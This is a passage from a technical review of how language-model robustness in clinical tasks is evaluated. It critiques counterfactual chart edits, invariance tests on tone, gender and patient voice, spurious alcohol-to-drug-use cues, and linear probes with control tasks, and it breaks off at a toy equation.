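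Three medical professionals also scored 100 of the results, and the language-model judge matched their majority score on 69. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.46 overall but only 0.16 for the surgery edits. The judge and the humans both gave the surgery edits very low average scores (0.10 and 0.09), but they often disagreed about which answers deserved credit, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single score.

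The surgery result may reflect faulty edits rather than what Turk calls a universal safety blind spot. In the human-scored sample, at least one annotator marked 29 of the 49 surgery cases as medically incoherent. Some edits, for example, added curative surgery for a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that does not change its recommendations in such a case may be right, but it scores 0. The average stays at about 0.10 without the 29 cases, but only 20 cases remain, between one and five per model.

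A second problem, which Turk calls incomplete propagation, remains even after the incoherent cases are excluded. To remove an operation from the history, a program deletes the entry that records the procedure, but other parts of an 80,000-character chart may still describe the patient as "post-op". A sensible reader would conclude that an entry is missing and still assume the patient had surgery. The scores fit this explanation, since the models did best when the edit added a failed treatment, the only kind of edit that usually doesn't contradict the rest of the chart. Nobody has yet measured how many edits left such traces.

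In a follow-up with 100 surgery edits, the models could look up sections of the chart with a tool instead of reading the whole chart at once. Claude Sonnet's score rose from 0.07 to 0.27 and GPT-5's from 0.07 to 0.24, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05. All six models looked up similar sections, so Turk suspects that GPT-5.4 reads the changed information but fails to act on it. The tool also cut off each section at 8 KB, which may have removed some of the contradicting text and made the edit more convincing. That could explain part of the improvement, but not why GPT-5.4 didn't improve.

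Fixing the scoring rules in advance stopped Turk from adjusting them to fit the results, but it didn't make them clinically correct. Turk wrote them alone, and no independent clinician reviewed them. Turk plans to exclude patients with metastatic cancer from the edits that add surgery, and to give half credit to a model that points out an incoherent chart.

### Changed vital signs and demographics in DeVisE

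*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these contradictions by changing a single number. Its 2026 version uses notes on 1,001 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. One patient is a woman with advanced lung cancer who arrives short of breath with a heart rate of 94. The edited note is identical except that her heart rate is 120. Models predict whether each patient will die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of stay will fall into.

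Each patient has a raw note and a templated note. The raw note contains everything from the discharge summary that a doctor could have known at admission, including the history and the examination. The templated note contains only age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs. For every vital sign, the team defined up to five classes from very low to very high and drew five new values from each. With the demographic edits, this gave 166,731 edited versions. The team used a file-comparison program to check that only the intended value had changed, and also reviewed the notes by hand.

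They first measured how likely the models found the text itself, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(t_n)\Big)$$

Here $t_n$ are the tokens of the note, and higher perplexity means less likely text. Perplexity rose as the edited value moved further from the original class, and it rose more in the templated notes. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the clinical change. But perplexity also rose when the edit made the patient healthier, so the increase doesn't show that a model distinguishes danger from recovery. An unusual number also raises perplexity, whatever its medical meaning.

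The predictions are more informative. The table shows averages over eight models. "Right direction" means the predicted risk or length of stay rose when the vital sign got worse and fell when it improved.

| Task and note | Accuracy | Predicted class changed | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, raw notes | 62% | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, templated notes | 84% | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay, raw notes | 29% | 3.4% | 65.2% |
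| Length of stay, templated notes | 26% | 29.0% | 81.0% |

The models can evidently use vital signs, because they respond to them strongly when the note contains little else. They respond much less in a raw note, but some of that drop is reasonable, because advanced lung cancer is a stronger predictor of the woman's chances than whether her heart rate is 94 or 120. A small response in a raw note is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

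The results for GPT-OSS-120B show why it's better to record probabilities as well as flip rates. On the templated notes, it changed its prediction of survival after only 1.6% of edits, and its scores suggest that it predicted survival for almost everyone. Since 93% of patients survived, that gave it 93% accuracy. Yet its probabilities moved in the right direction after 82% of edits. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B overreacted to edits, changing its mortality estimates even when the new value was in the same class as the old one.

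The models' low accuracy limits what these results can show. Guessing among the four ranges for length of stay would be right 25% of the time, and the models averaged 26 to 29%. Their predictions could move in the right direction even though they were barely better than chance. Two conventional classifiers trained on the templated data did about as badly, so the notes may not contain enough information for the task.

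The expected direction is also questionable for blood pressure, which accounts for 44% of the vital-sign edits. The study treats a systolic pressure of 90 to 119 as normal and 120 to 139 as high, although the average in this group is 129. Lowering a patient's pressure from 129 to 92 therefore counts as an improvement. In intensive care, many doctors would find 92 more worrying, and a model that agreed with them would lose credit. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that deviations in opposite directions can have different clinical effects.

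Some of the edited vital signs are barely compatible with life. The team drew "very low" heart rates evenly from 1 to 40 beats per minute, so about half are 20 or lower. "Very low" oxygen saturation runs from 1 to 91%, and about half of those values are below 46%. In an otherwise unchanged note, such a number looks like a typing error. The team mentions these rare values as a limitation. Drawing from values seen in real patients would solve the problem.

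Changing a patient's age had the largest effect of the demographic edits, and the models predicted longer stays for older patients. Age is a legitimate predictor, so this isn't an error in itself. Changing sex or ethnicity had a smaller average effect but changed the predicted class in up to 23% of cases for some models. Where differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White, Asian and Pacific patients. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues say this matches known disparities in health care. The models may have learned a real pattern, but one that a hospital shouldn't use to allocate care. Because the models' accuracy was so close to chance, the edits are better evidence that the models use ethnicity than that ethnicity helps them predict length of stay.

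Deb Purkayastha and colleagues ran a similar demographic test on 150 examination questions by adding a sentence about the patient's sex and ethnicity to the start. The models changed 20.3% of their answers. But the added sentence also gave an age, which defaulted to 45 if the program found none in the question's opening, so a question about a newborn could start by describing the patient as 45 years old. Some answers may have changed because of such contradictions.

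### When an unchanged answer is sound

Writing a valid edit is difficult, even for a model that can answer the original question. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic change that would turn a specified wrong option into the right one. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the questions correctly but succeeded at only 63.3% of the edits. In one failure, GPT-4o mini tried to change the most specific biopsy finding in a bowel disease by making the male patient female. It then gave the same answer as before, which was correct because sex doesn't affect that finding. A tester who used this edit on another model would have counted the correct, unchanged answer as a failure to update.

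These figures may exaggerate the difficulty, because the researchers always used the first alternative option as the target, and some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Language models, mostly GPT-4o mini, did all the judging, and no clinician checked the results. Still, a benchmark that relies on a language model to write its edits needs strong checks. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, a clinician accepted an edited chart only if the edits addressed the intended criterion, created no new reason to exclude the patient, and left the chart coherent. Many of Turk's surgery edits would fail the coherence requirement.

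Treatment choices are also complicated because several drugs may be acceptable. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) introduces ClinPivot, a benchmark of short cases that include an allergy, another illness or a second drug that makes the usual treatment unsafe. The right answers come from a database of relations between drugs and diseases. Six large models scored between 62 and 69% on ClinPivot, although all scored above 93% on ordinary examination questions.

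To guard against models that simply avoid the usual drug, Cho and colleagues keep the usual treatment correct in about 12% of items, where the new information only makes an alternative drug tempting. A language model also screened every item for clinical consistency and kept 87%. But the wrong options can include other drugs that treat the same disease, so a model may lose credit for an acceptable choice. The reported score also covers only the changed case. Without the model's answer to the original case, we can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from failing to update or from lacking knowledge of the treatment.

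Two of their figures are also hard to reconcile. Qwen-3-8B avoided the unsafe drug in only 41% of the relevant items but had an overall accuracy of 62%. If unsafe drugs appear in 88% of the test items, as they do in the whole dataset, its accuracy couldn't exceed about 49%. Either the test set has a much smaller share of these items or the two scores use different rules.

Even with a valid edit, the finding may be too weak to change the best answer, as in the version of the chest-pain case where the odds ended at 4 to 3. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) therefore grades a revised judgment on whether it matches both the direction and the strength of the new evidence. For trap cases, a tester could ask the model for the probability of each disease before and after the edit, then compare the shift with that of clinicians who see the same two cases without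 knowing the intended answers. If most clinicians also keep the old diagnosis, the case is a poor trap. If they switch but the model's probabilities hardly move, the model has probably ignored the finding or doesn't know what it means. Asking the model directly about the finding can show which explanation is right.

Editing findings in both directions can reveal a fault in models that would seem responsive if the findings were only made worse. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) changed the respiratory findings of intensive-care patients while keeping the previous assessment fixed. The models reacted more strongly to worsening than to an equally large improvement. For moderate and strong changes, this difference remained after adjusting for how far each estimate could still rise or fall.

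Zeng and Zhang also kept the current evidence fixed and raised the previously estimated risk from 10% to 90%, which increased the models' new estimates by 26.2 percentage points. This increase is a mistake if the earlier estimate adds nothing to the evidence the model already has. But if the earlier estimate rests on information that the current findings don't contain, Bayes' rule requires it to influence the new one, and the difference should stay at 80 points when the current findings are uninformative.

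## Changing details that should not affect the answer

In an invariance test, the tester changes a detail of a text that has no bearing on the question, and counts any change in the model's answer as an error. In the cough patient's note, a tester might replace "Chest X-ray" with "CXR", add a typo or move "Home today" to the start. The patient still doesn't have pneumonia, so the answer should stay "no". Invariance tests are part of CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020. With CheckList, testers judge a system only by its inputs and outputs, an idea borrowed from software engineering.

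Invariance tests and reversed statements catch opposite faults. A model that gets every original note right but switches between "yes" and "no" whenever anything in the text changes would get every reversed statement right and fail every invariance test. A model that only looks for the word "pneumonia" would pass the invariance tests, because its answer stays the same however the rest of the note is reworded, but it can't tell "pneumonia" from "no evidence of pneumonia".

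The tester has to be sure that an edit really leaves the meaning alone. Scores of textual similarity are no help, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" look alike to them. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, instead required the original question and its rewording to entail each other. Of 2,000 rewordings that GPT-4o-mini wrote, 1,776 satisfied at least two of three entailment classifiers, and a clinician rejected only 15 of those. One classifier had trained on MedNLI, where the hypothesis alone often gives away the label, so the clinician's check was worth having. For each question $p$ with verified rewordings $\mathcal{V}(p)$, they then measure

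$$\text{MVS}(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}(p)|} \sum_{p' \in \mathcal{V}(p)} \mathbf{1}\big[M(p) \neq M(p')\big]$$

where $M$ is the model's answer. This is a flip rate, except that now the ideal value is zero.

A model that rarely reverses its judgments isn't necessarily competent. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) describe a compressed Qwen3 model that rarely reversed its judgments when they retold cases in a more realistic, messier way. On a separate task, picking out the relevant facts from a noisy history, it scored 1.06 on their index, against 4.98 for GPT-5. Before the retelling, the model had got 39 of 40 judgments of urgency right, and it reversed only one, so they go too far in concluding that its judgments were absent rather than stable. But its stability in judging urgency didn't carry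 over to picking out relevant facts.

### Drinking, smoking and drug use

The social history in a clinical note records, among other things, whether the patient drinks, smokes or takes drugs. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked language models to extract the patient's drug use from such notes as current, past, or none/unknown. A note might say that the patient drinks occasionally and denies using drugs, and the right answer is then "none". They measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of notes without documented drug use for which the model reports some:

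$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

The table compares notes that document past or present drinking with notes that don't. None of them documents drug use.

| Model and prompt | Drinking documented | No drinking documented | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
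| Llama 3.1 70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples and step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |
| Med42 70B (medical), three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 50.7 |
| Med42 70B, three examples and step-by-step reasoning | 48.3% | 6.8% | 41.5 |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.9% | 15.9 |
| Qwen 72B, three examples and step-by-step reasoning | 29.0% | 19.8% | 9.2 |
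| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.3 |

Smoking had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 70B, whose rate was 61% for smokers and 30% for other patients. This is an extraction task, so a model that reports drug use because the patient drinks adds something to the record that the doctor didn't write, even though drinking and smoking may well help predict drug use.

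The difference in error rates between smokers' notes and other notes is better evidence of this shortcut than the overall error rate. With three examples, Qwen wrongly reported drug use in 53% of smokers' notes and 53% of the others. That rate is very high, but smoking can't be the reason for it, because it is the same in both groups.

The gap may not be due to the mentions of alcohol alone, because drinkers' notes may differ from other notes in other ways. Sakib and colleagues therefore deleted the mentions and ran the models again. The false-positive rate on the drinkers' notes fell by 6 to 14 points in all five set-ups they tested, so the mentions do influence the answers. For Llama 3.1 70B with instructions only, the rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The percentages imply 145 such notes, so there was a net reduction of 16 false positives.

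However, the same deletion also lowered Llama's rate on the other notes, to 25.2%, so the gap narrowed only from 37 points to 30. Mentions of alcohol therefore account for only about a fifth of the gap. Smoking may account for some of the rest, since 86 of the 145 notes also document smoking and the team never removed both at once. Removing one cue at a time can understate their combined effect, as it can when a note repeats a diagnosis.

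In one case the deletion made the results worse. Llama with three examples went from 11.7% to 16.2% on the notes without documented drinking. Many of these notes presumably say that the patient denies alcohol, and the model may have taken that as a sign that the patient doesn't use drugs either. If so, some of its correct answers had also come from the shortcut.

The errors differed by the patient's sex too.

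| False-positive rate | Women, drinking documented | Men, drinking documented | Women, no drinking documented | Men, no drinking documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 53.7% | 71.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 36.6% | 52.9% | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 22.0% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 68.3% | 60.6% | 47.2% | 46.3% |

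Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models use sex as an inappropriate signal. The evidence for this is weaker than for alcohol because the men and women are different patients with different notes, and nobody tested the same note with the sex changed. Men's notes might describe heavier drinking, for example. The groups are also small. The first row implies 41 women and 104 men whose notes document drinking, and a 17-point difference between groups of that size is only just statistically significant. For Qwen, the difference is reversed. The paper also reports rates by sex for notes that document both drinking and smoking, but those figures can't be right, since Llama's rate is above 81% for each sex but 73% overall.

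### What the prompts changed

Three worked examples greatly reduced Llama's false-positive rate in both groups of notes, but the gap between the groups stayed at 37 points, and the ratio of the two rates rose from 2.3 to 4.1. Llama became less likely to report drug use in general but relied no less on alcohol. Even the warning never to assume that one behaviour implies another had much the same effect.

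Asking for step-by-step reasoning was the only prompt that clearly narrowed Llama's gap. Sakib and colleagues compare the resulting 33.8% with the 66.2% from instructions alone. But the step-by-step prompt also included the three examples, so it is fairer to compare it with the 48.3% from examples without reasoning, which gives a reduction of about 14 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen most, reducing its gap from 62.8% to 29.0%.

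These figures cover only false positives, so a model that answered "none" for every patient would score a perfect 0%. Some of the improvement could come from models that now miss real drug use. Reporting results for the same prompts on notes that document drug use would show whether this is happening.

### Typing errors, tone and gender markers

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether a patient's gender or writing style affects the advice that language models give. They gave four models, including GPT-4, questions from synthetic cancer patients and from Reddit users, and edited each question in nine ways. They swapped the patient's gender or removed it; made the tone uncertain or "colourful"; added exclamation marks, typing errors or stray spaces; or put the whole text in lower or upper case. A smaller model then read each reply and recorded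 whether it recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a resource such as a test.

Models that sample their answers sometimes change their advice even when the text is identical, so the researchers ran the unedited questions several times and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining changes in advice.

| Edit | Extra changes in advice on managing at home, in points | Extra changes in advice on seeing a clinician, in points |
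|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 2.1 |

Many of the changes in recommendations reduced care. After the colourful edits, models wrongly switched to advising patients to stay at home 5.9 percentage points more often, judged against clinicians' replies. Overall accuracy on these questions didn't change, so the edits must have corrected about as many recommendations as they made wrong, and accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

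Under most edits, the models made more errors for women than for men when judging whether the patient should see a clinician. With stray spaces added, for instance, errors were about 7 points more common for women. The researchers also removed all gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's sex. Similar gaps appeared between the patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men, so removing the markers doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

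In a second experiment, the models diagnosed about 1,300 examination cases, some of them through a simulated conversation. Every edit lowered accuracy, by 5 to 9 points. These drops are oddly similar for such different edits. Stray spaces, for example, lowered accuracy about as much as a change of gender. Part of the drop might come from something else that all the edited runs had in common.

Llama-3-8B wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, so these also need a closer look. The colourful questions were 10 to 15% longer than the originals, and a rewrite that makes pain sound worse may be a good reason to change the advice. The team checked the rewrites by hand, but no clinicians answered the edited questions.

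### Edits that left the physicians' verdict unchanged

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did ask clinicians. Ten physicians answered the same three questions about original and edited cases. Three judged each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The edits covered gender and tone, and some were tiny. In one original case, the patient's arms "sometimes hurt" after sneezing, and in the colourful version they "really sometimes hurt".

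On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). The colourful edits lowered agreement by 10 points for GPT-4o and 16 points for Qwen2.5-32B. To exclude edits that had changed the case, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority gave the same recommendation for both versions.

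| Change in accuracy, in points | Average | Test or referral | See a clinician | Manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −10.9 (−14.2 in the paper) | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |

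DeepSeek's printed average doesn't match its three scores, although the other five averages do.

The physicians' row is not very informative, because the filter kept only the cases on which most of them hadn't changed their minds. But the filter didn't make the models look unstable, so their losses are real evidence of instability. Random variation between runs can't explain those losses either, since it would affect both versions equally. The most stable model, MedGemma, was also the least accurate on the original cases, at 74.2%.

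*Sense and Sensitivity* also found that the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that the edits tended to make this worse. The earlier study emphasised the opposite problem, a loss of needed care. The two studies used mostly different models and different measures, and the earlier one explicitly does not claim that any edit reliably pushes advice in one direction. Both found that tone alone can change a recommendation.

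### The patient's own words

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, rewrote the whole account instead of changing a few words. They had a Gemini model retell 1,000 examination cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient preoccupied with money and work, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses metaphors for symptoms. A second model checked that every original fact was still there. Three physicians reviewed 300 of the retellings and found no facts missing.

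The researchers tested 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and all of them were most accurate on the clinician's version. Average accuracy was 63.5% on that version, 54.6% for the patient with money worries and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphors. Larger models were more accurate, but the researchers found no sign that the voice affected them less.

One case shows how a model can miss a negation when the wording is unfamiliar. The patient has frontotemporal dementia, and the clinician's version states that there are no hallucinations. In the metaphorical version, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinician's version, 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. Given the metaphorical version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Most of the models apparently responded to the mention of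 phantoms and missed the denial.

The patients' retellings differ from the clinician's version in more than voice. They are more than twice as long, and most add a relevant detail such as a home remedy. About half don't state the age as a number. Singh and colleagues checked these differences one at a time. The drop in accuracy was the same for shorter and longer retellings and didn't depend on how much the generator had added. It was still 8.5 points where both patients gave their age. The generator had also accidentally attached the complete original case to 84 of the retellings about money and work. Accuracy on those was still 6.8 points lower than on the clinician's version, a drop that missing facts can't explain.

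One remaining difference is that Gemini wrote the patients' versions at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. The researchers therefore don't claim that voice alone causes the penalty. A neutral retelling at the same temperature and length would show whether it does.

The remedies followed the same pattern as those for drug use. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for every voice but didn't significantly narrow the gap in any model. Telling the model to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed 14% of the gap, and combining the two removed 22%. The gap shrank more, from 9.8 to 4.7 points, when the model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case and then answered from the rewrite alone. This also raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points.

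Having the model fill in a structured form instead of writing prose narrowed the gap just as much, but only because accuracy fell on both versions, and fell further on the clinician's than on the patients'. Rewriting also introduces errors, as 34% of the rewritten patient accounts state an age that the patient never gave, typically off by 8 years. A hospital that used this method would have to keep the patient's own words next to the rewrite.

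### Replacing the familiar answer

A tester can also change the options in a multiple-choice question without changing the case. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. The medical reasoning is the same, but a model can no longer succeed by recognising an answer that usually goes with such a case.

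| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of pattern matching. Pattern matching explains why a model would do well with "Reassurance" among the options and badly without it, but not why the models still got other answers right. Even Llama scored well above chance, and DeepSeek-R1 got only six fewer questions right. The two models trained for extended reasoning lost less accuracy than the other four, although all six date from early 2025 or before.

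The modified question is also harder for reasons unrelated to recognition. A model can answer the original by finding the best option, but to answer the modified one it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, and in medicine the second-best treatment is often defensible. The clinician couldn't confirm the new answer for 32 of the 100 questions, which suggests how often that happens. Models may also have learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct, which would be a different shortcut. No physicians took the modified test, so we don't know how much a person's score would drop. Rewording the correct option, for instance as "No treatment is needed", would isolate recognition better because it wouldn't make the question harder.

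### When a detail is irrelevant

Some of these edits change details that a doctor might properly consider. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022) faced this problem in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, an early study of models fine-tuned to predict diagnoses and in-hospital death. They changed the stated age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and compared the average predictions of three BERT-type models. The models had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, and differed only in their earlier training. Their AUROCs for predicting death were close, at 84.3%, 84.0% and 82.6%.

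The models reacted very differently to age. CORe's predictions varied with the patient's age much as the training data did, while BioBERT's hardly changed unless the patient was over 90. Age is a legitimate predictor of death, as it was of length of stay in DeVisE, so here it is a fault for a model not to change its answer. AUROC can't reveal such differences or measure the size of the predictions. For the same patients, PubMedBERT predicted an average risk of death of about 33% and BioBERT predicted 12%.

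All three models gave slightly lower risks when the note described the patient as transgender. The training data contained only seven such patients, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up on their relatively young age. If so, the models were using a shortcut that could harm an older transgender patient. On average, however, gender and ethnicity changed predicted mortality by less than two percentage points. The researchers didn't count any change as right or wrong, and argue that deciding which characteristics should matter requires medical knowledge.

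It is hard to be sure that a patient's sex is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Both studies of tone and gender excluded cases that depend on the patient's sex, and the later one searched for words such as "pregnant" and "prostate" to find them. That search wouldn't exclude a note about a man with chest pain. Chronic ischaemic heart disease is more common in men in MIMIC-III, so changing the patient's sex in that note could reasonably change the odds of the disease a little, even though nothing else in the note is specific to men.

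A patient's uncertainty can be evidence too. "I think I had a fever" is weaker evidence of a fever than "I had a fever of 39". Whether the difference should change the advice depends on how close the case is to a threshold. Suppose a doctor wants to see every patient with at least a 10% risk of serious illness. The right advice changes if the hedge lowers the estimated risk from 10.5% to 9.5%, but not if the drop is from 40% to 36%. So the physicians' unchanged verdict in *Sense and Sensitivity* doesn't prove that an edit was irrelevant, as the paper notes. Comparing the shifts in probability would help here, as with the trap cases.

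An explicit statement removes most of this difficulty. If a note says that the patient denies using drugs, and the question is what the note documents, then the patient's sex, age and drinking can't change the right answer. They could make a doctor doubt the denial, but the question isn't whether the denial is true. Invariance tests are best justified in extraction tasks like this one, and models failed them by a wide margin.

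## Looking inside the model: probes and interventions on representations

When a model reports drug use for a patient who drinks but denies using drugs, it may have failed to connect the denial with the drugs, or it may have connected them correctly but given more weight to the alcohol. Both faults produce the same wrong answer, so they are hard to tell apart by editing the note. Researchers who have a copy of the model can instead look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They can't do this with most commercial models, because the developers don't release the models.

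### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can recover a property from the activations. Suppose the property is whether a sentence affirms or negates a disease. The tester runs the model on several thousand labelled sentences and saves the activation vector $h$ from one layer, for instance at the last token. The model itself stays unchanged. The tester then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

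$$p(\text{negated} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for negated mentions and low for affirmed ones, and measures the accuracy on new sentences. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the model the property becomes readable.

A probe that predicts whether a diagnosis is negated with 92% accuracy may be relying on something other than negation. Suppose nine in ten mentions of pneumonia in the data are negated and nine in ten mentions of hypertension are affirmed. A probe could then get 90% right using only the name of the disease.

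In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from recognising words. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train a second probe to predict these labels. Each word keeps the same label wherever it occurs, so the second probe can predict labels in new sentences, but only by recognising the words, because the labels have no linguistic meaning. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real property minus the second probe's accuracy on the random labels. For example, accuracies of 92% and 70% give a selectivity of 22 points.

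In their experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It could memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

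A selectivity of 22 points doesn't mean that 22 points of the accuracy come from the property. The control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. A probe can also pass a random-label control and still rely on a cue that the control doesn't test for, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property.

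A better control is built around the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from the activations at one point in a chain of reasoning. Success rates differ by position in the chain, so the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A control probe trained on these labels could learn only the success rate at each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. For clinical text, a tester could shuffle the labels among mentions of the same disease. The probe that uses only disease names would then score 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

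### Can a probe read the strength of evidence?

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used linear probes on 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to predict how strong the evidence for a clinical claim is, on a four-level scale from high to very low. He also asked the models to state the grade themselves, either from instructions alone or after seeing eight graded examples.

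| Method | AUROC | Accuracy, four grades | Rank correlation with the true grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 71.8% | 47.0% | 0.37 |
| Grade stated by the model, instructions only | – | 22.2% | −0.03 |
| Grade stated by the model, eight examples | – | 21.8% | 0.08 |
| Classifier using only word and character frequencies | 78.9% | – | – |
| Probe tested on a grading system it wasn't trained on | 52.0% | – | – |
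| Always answering "low" | 50.0% | 48.5% | – |

The figures for probes and models are medians, and the last row follows from the composition of the test set.

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about evidence strength that they fail to express, but the reported accuracy gap of 25 to 27 points overstates the difference. Nearly half of the test claims are graded "low", so always answering "low" would beat the median probe. The probe had learned the proportions of the grades from 14,425 training claims. The models got either no examples or an equal number for each grade, neither of which showed that "low" was the most common. The rank correlations are a fairer comparison, and the probe is still clearly ahead on them.

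The stated grades may also be poor because the claims don't contain enough information. About 96% of the graded claims are findings from single trials, and each grade depends on whether an automated rating of the trial's risk of bias falls in the top, middle or bottom band of the collection. The model's input is one sentence about the result, which doesn't show how well the researchers ran the trial or where the bands begin.

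The probe had the same sentence and apparently used its vocabulary. The classifier that counted words and characters scored higher than the probe for any of the 22 models, and adding the activations to it lowered its score. The usual control, training probes on shuffled labels, would not have revealed this. Those probes had an AUROC of 44.8%, 27 points below the real ones, which looks like good selectivity. A probe trained on two of the three grading systems in the data did no better than chance on the third. Tayebi Arasteh accordingly describes the signal as largely lexical.

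Another control separated grade from truth, since well-supported claims are more often true. The dataset contains 6,962 true findings from trials and 6,962 matched false ones that report the opposite result in the same style. Tayebi Arasteh took the difference between the average activations of the true and false claims as a "truth direction", and fitted a direction for the grade in a similar way. On a subset in which grade and truth were unrelated, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 50.4%, compared with 84.2% in the full collection. The two directions were also at right angles.

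This is reasonable evidence that the probe wasn't simply detecting truth. It is weaker evidence that the models represent evidence strength as something separate, because the strong and weak claims in the balanced subset came largely from different sources. The probe separated them almost perfectly (99.9%), which suggests that it was detecting the source. The right angle between the two directions adds little evidence, because the angle was also 89 degrees in the full collection, where one direction predicted the other well. Almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

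A probe for assertion status also needs to be compared with a word-count classifier, which will detect many negations from the word "no" without using the model's representations. A harder test would be to train the probe on "no evidence of pneumonia" and test it on "pneumonia was ruled out".

### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a flawless probe shows only that the information is present. For example, two tiny models could each store two numbers about a note, where $m$ is 1 if the note mentions pneumonia and $n$ is 1 if the note negates it. Each model answers "yes" if its score $z$ is above zero.

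$$z_{\text{spotter}} = 4m - 2 \qquad\qquad z_{\text{reader}} = 4m - 4n - 2$$

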